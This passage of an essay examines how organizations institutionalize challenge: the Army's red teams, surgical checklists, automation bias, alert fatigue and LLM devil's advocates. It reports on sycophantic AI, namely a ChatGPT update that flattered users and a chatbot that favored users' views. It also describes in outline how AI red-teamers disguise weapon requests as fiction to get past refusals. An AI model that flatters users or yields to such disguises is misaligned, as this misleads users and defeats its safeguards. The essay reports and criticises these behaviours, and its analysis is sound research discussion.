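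Five years later, Lieutenant Colonel Lex Oren, who had managed staffing requirements for the Army Reserve, found in *Maximize Your Returns* (2026) that Army doctrine still calls for red teams, particularly when planners wargame and compare courses of action. He counted 10 mentions of red teams in the Army's planning manual, which has more than 400 pages, and 61 in the Marine Corps' manual. He takes this as a sign that the Marines lead the other services. But the Marine Corps had closed its own red team school at Quantico a couple of years before the Army decided to close the one at Fort Leavenworth.

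Oren's other count, of positions coded for a trained red team member, is more informative. On September 5, 2024, the Army's staffing database listed 235 such positions across the active Army, the National Guard and the Army Reserve, or about one for every 4,000 soldiers. Even this overstates the capability, because a position may be vacant, its holder may never have taken the course, or a qualified holder may not get into the planning meetings. Graduates of the old school also retire each year, and the Army has no equivalent course to train replacements. Some teaching survives in special operations, in cyber units and, as Gerber notes, in scattered school courses and online modules.

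That count is now out of date, because the Army removed the designated red team slots from its divisions in September 2025, according to Garri Hendell's *Farewell US Army's Red Team, long live red teaming* (The Forge, 2026). In a sense this was more honest than keeping them, since the staffing tables now match what most divisions were doing. But doctrine still calls for a red team, and a planner whose division has nobody trained for one will probably give the role to whichever officer is free that afternoon. The planner can hardly do better, so the review can become a sham without anyone deciding that it should.

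Hendell attributes the decline partly to a change in the kind of war the Army expects. Counterinsurgency put units into societies they did not understand, which made it valuable to question their own assumptions. The Army then went back to preparing for large conventional battles. Units at their home bases mostly train on tasks with a well-defined end state, which give a red team little to question. He thinks red teaming survives informally in some units and that the Army's enthusiasm for innovation could take its place, although so far that enthusiasm has mostly produced equipment.

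Few people have publicly defended the closure, but logos52, an anonymous graduate of the school, calls it "100% justified" in the blog post *On Red Team's Closure*. The blogger argues that the methods needed long workshops and trained facilitators, assumed that busy leaders could behave like a permanent think tank, and slowed decisions down in practice. An unsigned blog post is weak evidence, but Hoffman concedes part of the point. The longest version of the course, at 12 weeks, was more than some commands could absorb, and his own company has since simplified the techniques. The blogger would have kept about a fifth of the program and built it into everyday planning, but the Army closed the school without naming a successor.

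Gerber concludes that "red team" became "more branding than practice". The evidence supports her on the loss of schools, staff and standing teams. It is much weaker on whether American war plans got worse, because nobody has compared plans that went through a red team with plans that didn't. Oren cites two successes, the Normandy deception of 1944 and the invasion of Panama in 1989. In his account, planners in both cases understood the enemy well, which is closer to a red cell's work than a red team's. He also argues that red teams would have prevented the planning failures in Iraq, which is impossible to check.

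### Making challenge everyone's job

The British move from red teams to a "red team mindset" resembles the reform the anonymous blogger wanted, but it means training everyone while still forming separate teams for the hardest questions. The UK Ministry of Defence's handbook offers quick techniques that anyone can use under time pressure, along with slower ones for complex problems. The slower techniques can take several hours and "are best conducted by a separate red team".

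There are good reasons to spread the work of objecting among the planners. They are already in the room and have the data, so they can raise objections directly in the discussion. They can question an assumption on the first day, before anyone has spent a week building on it. Like the women in the Berkeley traffic experiment, they can also choose what to object to, so their objections are more likely to be authentic.

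A review team's effect also depends on how many plans it reviews and how well it chooses them. Suppose a headquarters produces 100 plans a year, three of them seriously flawed, and a separate team has time to review ten and corrects half of the flawed ones it sees. If it picks the ten at random, it will correct 0.15 plans a year on average. A short course for all the planners would do as well if it led them to correct 5 percent of the flawed plans. But if the team is good at picking risky plans and reviews two of the three flawed ones, it will correct one plan a year. To match that, the course would have to lead planners to correct a third of the flawed plans, which is a lot to expect.

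The argument against having planners review their own plans is that they have to find mistakes in reasoning that seemed sound to them at the time. Authority and consensus influence them as much as anyone. They also have to finish the plan, and questioning it takes time from their other work.

The loss of a mindset is also easy to miss. When the Army closed its school, a retired general protested and Forbes ran an article. If British planners gradually stop questioning their assumptions, there will be no budget cut or office closure to report. An organization short of money can also adopt the mindset without the teams and still follow much of the handbook.

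Gerber and Oren both want more trained planners, but they disagree about dedicated challengers. Gerber would teach every planner the basics, perhaps in a two-hour module, and give permanent teams only to commands that continuously plan for major wars, such as Indo-Pacific Command. Africa Command or Space Command might need only an outside review during exercises and when plans change. Oren wants trained red team members in every division, brigade and battalion, down to units of only about 600 soldiers. They would be drawn from across the staff and present for the whole planning process.

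Oren argues that this would be cheap because the Army could add the red team code to existing jobs, such as the plans officer's, instead of creating new posts. A battalion's plans officer would then also have to challenge the battalion's plans, and headquarters could report thousands of coded positions within a year or two even if no plan had changed. Gerber more cautiously proposes that the military study which arrangement works best in which command. This is the only one of these ideas that would produce evidence about effects.

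### What happened to the surgical checklist

The effect of making a promising procedure compulsory is easier to see in medicine than in the military, because hospitals count deaths and no army publishes a count of its bad plans.

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the operating team goes through aloud before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Some are simple checks of the patient's identity or the site of the operation. Others require the surgeon, the anesthetist and the nurses to say what worries them about the case. Like assigned challenge, these create a moment when raising a problem is part of the job.

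Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested a checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities, including Seattle, Manila and New Delhi. They compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had surgery afterward. The death rate fell by almost half, and major complications fell from 11 to 7 percent. Health authorities in many countries soon made the checklist compulsory.

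In 2010, Ontario's government began requiring hospitals to report publicly on their use of the surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) used records of more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals to compare the three months before each hospital adopted the checklist with three months afterward. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86 percent to 3.82 percent, and the small fall in deaths could easily have been due to chance.

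| Where | Comparison | Deaths without the checklist or program | Deaths with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals worldwide (2009) | Before and after | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 101 hospitals in Ontario (2014) | Before and after | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Two hospitals in Norway (2015) | Departments started in random order | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| 14 hospitals in South Carolina (2017) | 2010 against 2013, with other hospitals for comparison | 3.38% | 2.84% |

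The Ontario result rules out an effect anywhere near the pilot's for those hospitals and months, but the checklist could still be useful. The margin of error runs from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise, and a fall of even 10 percent would save many lives across a province.

The pilot may have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, so any other improvement made during that year would count in the checklist's favor, and the staff knew that researchers were watching them. The Ontario study had no comparison hospitals either. Its critics also objected that three months is a short time for a team to change its habits, that the government required the checklist without a province-wide training program, and that the figures included many low-risk operations, in which there were few deaths to prevent. Hospitals reported using the checklist in more than nine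 operations out of ten, but nobody had independently watched them do it. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety researcher at Harvard, argued in an accompanying editorial that the most likely explanation for the Ontario result was that teams had not really used the checklist.

If Leape is right, Ontario is a case of policy–practice decoupling. An observational study from Texas makes this plausible, though it covered only one children's hospital. The hospital's records showed that teams completed the checks before the first cut every time, but when Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations there for *Implementing a surgical checklist*, no team completed every item.

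Means–ends decoupling is also possible. Ontario's surgical teams may have followed the checklist reasonably well but gained little because they already did most of what it requires. The Ontario data can't separate this explanation from poor use, since the researchers had only hospitals' own reports of compliance. The difference matters to a health ministry because training could fix poor use but would achieve little if the checks were already routine.

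Later results are more encouraging, at least where hospitals had help. In Norway, Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to surgical departments in random order, so some other change is much less likely to explain the result. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent, but the fall in deaths across the two hospitals was not statistically significant. In South Carolina, Haynes and colleagues (2017) followed 14 hospitals that completed a voluntary program of coaching and support. Their death rate fell, while the rate in the state's other hospitals rose slightly, from 3.50 to 3.71 percent. Hospitals that complete a voluntary program are probably better run than the rest, so the program may not explain the whole difference.

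These studies suggest that the checklist can work, but that requiring it is not enough. I expect merely requiring an assigned challenge would work even less well.

A surgical checklist covers known dangers, so even a bored team that reads it out may catch a missing antibiotic. Reading out a form won't work for a staff officer, who has to find a weakness that isn't on any list.

### Red teaming AI models for show

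AI developers have adopted the military term "red teaming", but they usually use it to mean trying to make a model misbehave. Testers might ask a chatbot for help with a weapon, disguise the request as fiction when it refuses, and record which disguises work. This is more like a security team breaking into a network than staff officers questioning a war plan. Companies can still turn it into a ritual by running the exercise and announcing that they did, then releasing the model unchanged and on schedule.

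Outside demand grew quickly. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to report their red team test results to the government. A few months later, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues (2024) compared exercises that companies had described publicly and reviewed the research on them. They found little agreement about what testers should look for, who should do the testing or what should happen to the results. They concluded that red teaming is useful, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that make people feel safe without protecting them much. In a study published the same year and quoted by Gerber, the research institute Data & Society observed that organizations often "enroll red teaming for optics".

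Both criticize how companies used and described red teaming, but neither measured how often it changed a release. A company can also test seriously and describe the work vaguely, since it has good reasons not to publish a working method for getting weapons advice out of its model. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a vague account whether the testing was thorough.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing. The testing is meant to identify and reduce serious risks, so a file of test reports should not be enough by itself. In practice, that will depend on whether regulators ask what a company did about the findings.

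Evidence also suggests that testing before release sometimes matters. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than earlier models, because its tests could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon. The company had decided beforehand which results would require the safeguards, which made an unwelcome result harder to explain away.

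A month earlier, OpenAI had released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. According to the company, some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model's behavior felt slightly off. Nobody had ordered them to object, so their remark was some evidence of a real problem. But OpenAI went ahead because the standard evaluations and trials with a small number of users looked good. It withdrew the update within days and promised to be willing to block future releases on its testers' judgment, even when the numbers looked good.

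## How years of checking a reliable machine weaken the check

OpenAI's testers noticed that something was off with the model, and the company released it anyway. Reviewers can also stop noticing problems. Someone who has approved hundreds of good outputs in a row may check the next one less well, even if they take the job seriously and have as much time and authority as they did on their first day. The brigade's staff officer faces this risk if the planning system's first choice is sound 97 times in a hundred.

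### Accepting the machine's answer

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can make people follow bad advice or miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. *Complacency* is the related habit of monitoring a machine less carefully than one should.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and the other tasks compete with the machine for their attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not cure it. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions did not prevent it.

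Attention is limited, so it makes sense to focus it where things go wrong. A staff officer who has a full-time job besides the challenge role has good reason to check a machine less closely when it is nearly always right. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review of the evidence, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), concluded that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

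Air defense crews have both relied too much on automated systems and wrongly overruled them. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the USS Vincennes's combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down, killing all 290 people on board.

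Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on this question in a security setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answer about 20 percent of the time, those with a moderate background 25 percent, and those with the most 16 percent. The researchers think people who know a little about AI overestimate it, while those who know more understand its limits.

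Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, little better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who can barely do the task has good reason to take advice from a well-tested system. The curve therefore shows who follows AI advice, but it doesn't show who follows it too much.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the question, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. Among trials with wrong advice, the researchers estimated rates of about 8 and 18 percent, after adjusting for differences such as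 practice scores.

Both groups also kept their first answer after receiving correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which the researchers call algorithm aversion. This figure seems to include trials in which the person already agreed with the advice. Each person did five easier rounds and four of the nine conditions involved AI, so 702 people should have produced about 1,560 trials with AI advice. The researchers counted 1,592, so they can't have left out the trials in which the person and the AI agreed. People probably rejected good advice in far fewer than 45 percent of trials.

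Kahn and colleagues cautiously credit the cadets' military education and AI training. If they are right, that would be encouraging, because the 2010 review was pessimistic about training. But the cadets were also better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice compared with 52 percent, and they took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. The statistical adjustment accounts for the difference in skill better than the difference in timing.

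The median cadet finished in 12 minutes, and Horowitz and Kahn's experiment was also a single session, so neither study shows how people behave after two hundred good recommendations. Other recent research is not much closer to the staff officer's situation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong, and 20 of them used novices. Attempts to improve people's reliance helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

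### Missing what rarely appears

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images of everyday objects. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

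It also occurs among professionals at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent in the session, according to the summary *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*.

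The cases were the same in both settings, so their difficulty can't explain the gap. But the settings differed in other ways, since radiologists in a test session know that someone is studying them and don't have a day's other work to finish. The study ran for nine months but doesn't show that anyone got worse during that time, and these radiologists had already spent their careers looking for something rare.

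How often each kind of fault appears also seems to matter. Players of a baggage-screening game looked for 78 illegal items, of which 30 appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. They found 27 percent of those rare items but 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. By analogy, an officer who often finds fuel shortages in the system's plans may stay alert to them but still overlook an ally who is about to leave.

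### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer can miss a fault through being unable to tell it from something harmless, or through needing a lot of evidence before reporting anything. Signal detection theory separates the two. *Hits* are the share of faulty cases that the reviewer reports, and *false alarms* are the share of sound cases that the reviewer wrongly reports. The function *z* turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. Then:

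sensitivity: d' = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms)

criterion: c = −½[*z*(hits) + *z*(false alarms)]

A reviewer with higher sensitivity is better at telling faulty cases from sound ones. A criterion of 0 means the reviewer leans neither way, and a positive criterion means the reviewer leans toward "nothing wrong here". In the example below, the hit rates match the 7 and 30 percent miss rates in Wolfe's experiment. The false alarm rates are invented to show what happens if only the criterion changes.

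| | Half of cases faulty | One case in 100 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 93% | 70% |
| False alarms | 7% | 0.76% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | 0.95 |

The reviewer in the right-hand column misses over four times as many faults but is just as good at recognizing them. They have become more reluctant to say that something is wrong, so they also raise fewer false alarms.

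Experiments show roughly this. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted toward "nothing there" by 1.80 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell when a target was present, differed by 0.13, which could easily be chance. The shift was not reliably different between professionals and novices. The 1.80 is probably too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. Even a much smaller shift could still matter.

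Moving the criterion can be sensible. Suppose the reviewer in the table checks 1,000 cases, ten of them faulty. With the original criterion of 0, they would miss about one fault and raise about 69 false alarms. With the stricter criterion, they would miss about three faults and raise about eight false alarms, making about 11 mistakes instead of about 70. The shift suits a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible or to avoid wasting colleagues' time.

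Shifting the criterion is a mistake if a missed fault is much worse than a false alarm. In this example, the original criterion causes less total harm if a miss is more than about 27 times as bad as a false alarm. Sending a column into a valley its ally has left is surely more than 27 times as bad as spending another hour on a sound plan. But the wasted hour irritates the officer every week, and he or she may never see the disaster.

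### Why looking harder may not be enough

A common response to missed faults is to train people to recognize them. In the table's example, if the criterion stayed where it was, training would have to raise sensitivity from 2.95 to about 4.86 to restore the hit rate to 93 percent. A quarter of that increase would reduce misses from 30 to about 22 percent. That would be worthwhile, but the reviewer already has enough skill to find 93 percent of the faults and isn't using it.

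Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to reduce the prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes these attempts, which included making people respond more slowly, having two people search together, and mixing in more common targets. Detection of rare targets increased only when they inserted short bursts in which targets were frequent and told people after each answer whether it was right. False alarms also rose, as one would expect if the bursts moved the criterion. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* deals with a related remedy, planting known targets in the work.

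The failure of paired searching suggests that adding a second reviewer may not fix a review that has become lax. Both reviewers see the same long run of sound plans, so both learn to expect another one.

Some recent work suggests that effort and attention matter more than the criterion account implies. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people's interest in the task can reduce the effect, and so can falsely telling them that they missed targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people about their attention while they searched for rare or common targets, and they attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. If they are right, shorter sessions or more varied work might help where lectures on vigilance wouldn't. Haste also causes some misses in the laboratory.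 People who have pressed the "no" key many times in a row can press it before they have finished looking, and they catch some of these mistakes if they can correct their last answer.

Feedback makes the shift larger. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, people told after each trial whether they were right became more reluctant to report a target than people who received no feedback, presumably because nearly every message confirmed that there had been nothing to find. A planning staff gets similar feedback whenever an operation goes well. But success is poor evidence that the review was right, because a seriously flawed plan can still succeed through luck, for example if the enemy never learns that the pass is unguarded.

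When people judge ambiguous cases without feedback, rarity can push them the other way. David Levari and colleagues asked people to sort items, shown one at a time, into categories with no sharp boundary. As one category became rarer, people widened it to include items they would earlier have left out. Caruso and colleagues describe this as, in a sense, the opposite of the prevalence effect. Reviewing plans has features of both tasks. Like Levari's, it has no sharp line between categories, here flawed and sound plans, and the officer often never learns whether an objection was right. As serious flaws become rarer, a conscientious officer might therefore start to treat small ones as serious.

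Nobody seems to have tested which tendency is stronger when people review military or business plans. The search experiments used pictures that people could judge in seconds, whereas judging a plan takes much longer and requires an argument. A reasonable guess is that officers who can stay silent will object less over the years, while those who have to say something will object to smaller things.

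### Objections that people learn to dismiss

The commander has the opposite problem if most of the objections are needless. The best evidence of what happens then comes from hospital software, which may warn a doctor ordering a drug that the patient is allergic to it, that it interacts with another drug or that the patient already takes something similar. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts.

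A doctor can be right to override an alert, for example when the patient has taken both drugs together for years. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 alerts from a three-year period. Clinicians overrode 52.6 percent of them, and the researchers judged 53 percent of a sample of those overrides to be appropriate. The alerts were needless often enough that doctors learned to dismiss them, including many they should have followed.

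These figures don't show that doctors had become worse over the three years. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (2017), Jessica Ancker and colleagues looked more directly at the effect of repetition. Clinicians became about 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders repeated earlier ones about the same patient. But the researchers found no sign that clinicians grew tired of a new alert just because time had passed. The number of alerts and how often they repeated old information seemed to matter more. The study was observational, so sicker patients may have both triggered more reminders and given clinicians better reasons to ignore them.

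A devil's advocate who must object to every plan is like software that warns about every prescription. A commander who ignored every objection would be right about 97 out of 100 plans, and would usually go months without seeing any sign of a mistake.

When the officer objects to every plan, the objection itself is no evidence against the plan, so the commander can learn only from the officer's reasons. But a long run of needless objections makes the commander less inclined to listen to those reasons. Ancker's results suggest that raising the same objection in every meeting would be the worst habit. A commander who has heard the same objection about the weather forty times will probably stop listening before the officer raises a new one about the bridge.

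Formal dissent differs from software alerts in ways that should slow its decline. A doctor can dismiss a drug alert with one click, while a commander has to sit through an objection and can ask the officer whether they really mean it. An objection can also improve a sound plan, whereas a needless drug alert only wastes time. Still, an officer who has to raise an objection every week will often have nothing important to say.

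### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer can keep paying attention and still lose the ability to do the work without the machine. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish overreliance, a failure of judgment in a particular case, from overdependence, a lasting habit of letting the machine do what one could do oneself. Either can erode skill. The reviewer may rarely notice the loss, because it makes no difference while the machine is available and right.

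The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four centers in Poland that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. Doctors then used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The 19 endoscopists in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

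The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Doctors found one in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 percent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent). Allowing for the margin of error, this fall of six percentage points could be as small as 1.6 points or as large as 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

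It is less certain that the AI caused the decline. The study was observational and had no comparison centers that went without the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. For example, the workload rose. The centers carried out 795 of the study's colonoscopies before the software arrived and 1,382 afterward, including those done with AI, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

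The examinations with AI give another reason for caution. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, also below the 28.4 percent they had found without it a few months earlier, even though such software increases detection in most trials. Either the doctors' own searching had deteriorated too much for the software to make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the extra work lowered detection in both groups. The last two explanations would account for at least part of the fall without any loss of skill.

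If the AI did cause the fall, three months is very little time for a doctor who has done 2,000 colonoscopies to forget how to find a polyp. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen. That habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but nobody tested whether detection recovered when doctors worked without the software for a while. A longer study would also have to follow doctors who trained with AI from the start and never learned to find polyps without it.

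None of the studies here that cover months or years followed the same people closely enough to show how their checking changed as they gained experience with a reliable machine. Evans and colleagues measured established radiologists, Nanji and colleagues added up three years of alerts, and the colonoscopy study compared two short periods. The claim that years of checking weaken a reviewer therefore rests partly on extending these results to longer periods.

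A planning staff probably risks losing the ability to write a plan. An officer who has spent years reading the system's courses of action may still check correctly whether the fuel is sufficient. But to notice that the best plan is missing from the list, the officer has to be able to think of it, and that takes practice in writing plans, which the system now does.

As the system improves, the staff get even less practice at finding serious flaws. If they check 100 plans a year and 3% have serious flaws, they have three flawed plans a year to learn from. If the rate falls to 0.3%, they will see one about every three years and four months, and an officer on a two-year posting may never see one.

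Ibrahim and colleagues point out that losing a skill matters less when the tool is very reliable, as with calculators and mental arithmetic. The same is true of a weakened check. If reviewers correct half of the flawed plans from the first system, 15 in every thousand plans still go ahead with a serious flaw, compared with fewer than three if they correct only a tenth of the flawed plans from the better system. The commander would be better off with the better system, even with worse reviewers, at least until the enemy jams the network and the staff have to plan an operation themselves.

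## When software plays the devil's advocate

A program can read the hundredth plan of the year as carefully as the first, and it has no career or working relationships to protect when it objects. The staff officer in the valley example has ten minutes and half-remembered figures, while a language model could list the assumptions behind all three plans in seconds. These advantages should raise *s*, the share of flawed plans that draw a strong objection.

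People may still not act on the objection, because everyone knows the software was told to object. Without such instructions, it tends to agree. In an experiment with 1,500 people, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) recorded which way they were leaning on a decision before some of them discussed it with an ordinary chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning than if it opposed it. An organization that wants software to object therefore has to assign it to do so, and in the Berkeley experiments, assigning a person to object weakened their argument even when they were sincere.

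### Arguing against a machine's recommendation

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, came closest to testing the commander's situation. They recruited 350 people online, who worked in 120 groups of two or three. Each group read the profiles of eight criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Members first made their own predictions, then saw a prediction from an AI system called RiskComp, discussed the case by chat and voted.

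The researchers gave RiskComp a blind spot. They left Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offenses out of its training data, and its predictions for such people were poor. They then compared groups that had no devil's advocate with groups that had one of four kinds, all running on the language model GPT-3.5:

- one that opened the discussion with three short objections to RiskComp's prediction
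- one that opened with three short objections to the majority's first opinion
- one that objected to RiskComp's prediction throughout and replied to what people wrote
- one that objected to the majority's opinion throughout and replied to what people wrote

Only the advocate that kept arguing against RiskComp produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy (*p* = 0.047). The gain was 0.135 standard deviations per case, or at most about seven percentage points, which is half a case in eight. Even that result is weak evidence, because with four advocates to compare against the control groups, the chance of at least one such result could be as high as 19 percent if none of them had any effect.

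When RiskComp was wrong, none of the advocates reliably changed how often groups agreed with it. When it was right, groups that had read three opening objections to its prediction agreed with it slightly more often than the control groups did, though chance could explain the difference (*p* = 0.062). So there is no good evidence that any of the advocates stopped people from following bad advice, which was their main purpose. The gain in accuracy came mostly from defendants like those in RiskComp's training data, not from the ones it handled worst.

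One reason may be that the advocate saw RiskComp's prediction but knew nothing about how the researchers had trained it. In one group it asked whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants, a good question that nobody in the chat could answer. The officer who suspects that the allied unit will leave has the same problem if the staff can't check.

RiskComp was also much less accurate than the valley's planning system. It was right about only 18 (56 percent) of the 32 defendants in the pool from which the researchers drew the cases. An advocate that always opposed it would have been right 44 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for an officer who always opposes the planning system's first choice. If it is hard for software to turn people away from bad advice under those conditions, it will probably be harder when the advice is nearly always good.

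More encouragingly for the commander, the advocates did somewhat better against the machine's prediction than against the group's opinion, although the difference was also of borderline significance (*p* = 0.064). This may be because people accept criticism of a program more easily than criticism of their own views.

The groups that argued with the most successful advocate had the longest discussions and the best results, but they rated their own performance lowest and found their teammates' information less useful than the control groups did. The managers in Schweiger's study also made better decisions but liked them less. An organization that judges a software advocate by user ratings might therefore drop the most effective version.

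Some of the advocate's faults came from an old model, GPT-3.5, which repeated itself and asked about facts that were not in the profiles. Participants made fun of it or stopped answering, and one wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own". Current models argue far better, so the 2024 results probably understate how good software's objections can now be. The results are less informative about whether people will act on better objections.

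### Counterarguments and relayed doubts

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study from the South Korean university UNIST, examined groups in which disagreement felt risky. Each of the 12 groups had one "junior" and three "seniors", who believed they would decide whether the junior got a bonus. The seniors' instructions favored a safe choice, and the junior's favored a bold one. Each group made one decision on its own and one with GPT-4o, which posted a polite counterargument after about every eight messages.

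People were more satisfied with the discussion and the decision when the software took part. Their *psychological safety*, the feeling that they could disagree without being punished, did not reliably change. A junior participant said afterward, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." The decisions, such as whom to promote, had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the software improved them.

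Software can also pass on a real person's objection. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, described a system that lets a junior member send it a doubt privately. The program rewords the doubt and posts it as its own. If the junior has sent nothing, the program posts a counterargument it generated itself, so readers can't tell which messages began with a person. An ordinary anonymous suggestion box reveals that somebody disagrees, and in a group of four the others can easily guess who. The designers expected their system to make juniors feel safer.

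When the team tested the relay, juniors felt less safe. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, report on 96 people in 24 groups with the same mix of seniors and juniors. Every group made one decision without software. For the other decision, half of the groups had software that wrote its own counterarguments, and half had software that also relayed the junior's doubts. Juniors rated their experience on a scale from 1 to 7:

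| Juniors' average rating | No software | Software's own counterarguments | Relayed doubts as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Only the junior knew that the software was relaying some of the junior's own doubts, so the seniors treated those messages like the ones the software had written. The chat labeled every message from the software as coming from an AI, and one senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it". The junior lost nothing when seniors ignored the software's counterarguments, but had to watch when they ignored the junior's own doubt and couldn't defend it without revealing who had raised it. Final decisions followed the seniors' preferences about 80 percent of the time.

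Being ignored may not explain the whole drop. Juniors with the relay had to write to the software while following the main discussion, then wait for its next turn. One complained that the software had made the idea sound too formal. There were also only 12 of these juniors. A faster relay that let people approve the wording might do less harm.

The study that found a favorable result for the software's own counterarguments probably shares participants with the 2025 experiment, so it does not independently confirm that experiment. In both, juniors who received these counterarguments had an average safety score of 4.08 with the same standard deviation, and several interview remarks are almost identical.

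The relay also has a problem that better software can't fix, because the officer's protection depends on it. If a program posts its own objection whenever the officer has none, the commander sees one every time and can't tell from its arrival whether a person was worried.

The program could instead label a relayed message as the view of someone on the staff. That would restore the evidence that a colleague holds the view, but it would also bring back the risk that others guess who sent it, which is smaller in a headquarters of sixty than in a group of four. Simply telling everyone that the relay exists might also make them take the software more seriously, since any message could come from a colleague. Lee and colleagues did not test either arrangement.

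A software advocate might still help by making it easier for a person to object openly, as a human advocate may have done in Greitemeyer's 2009 experiment. The Korean juniors felt less alone when the software wrote counterarguments, but they didn't say more, typing an average of 535 characters compared with 578 for juniors without software. Juniors with the relay typed 709, although that increase was not reliable once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

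### How much the objections themselves add

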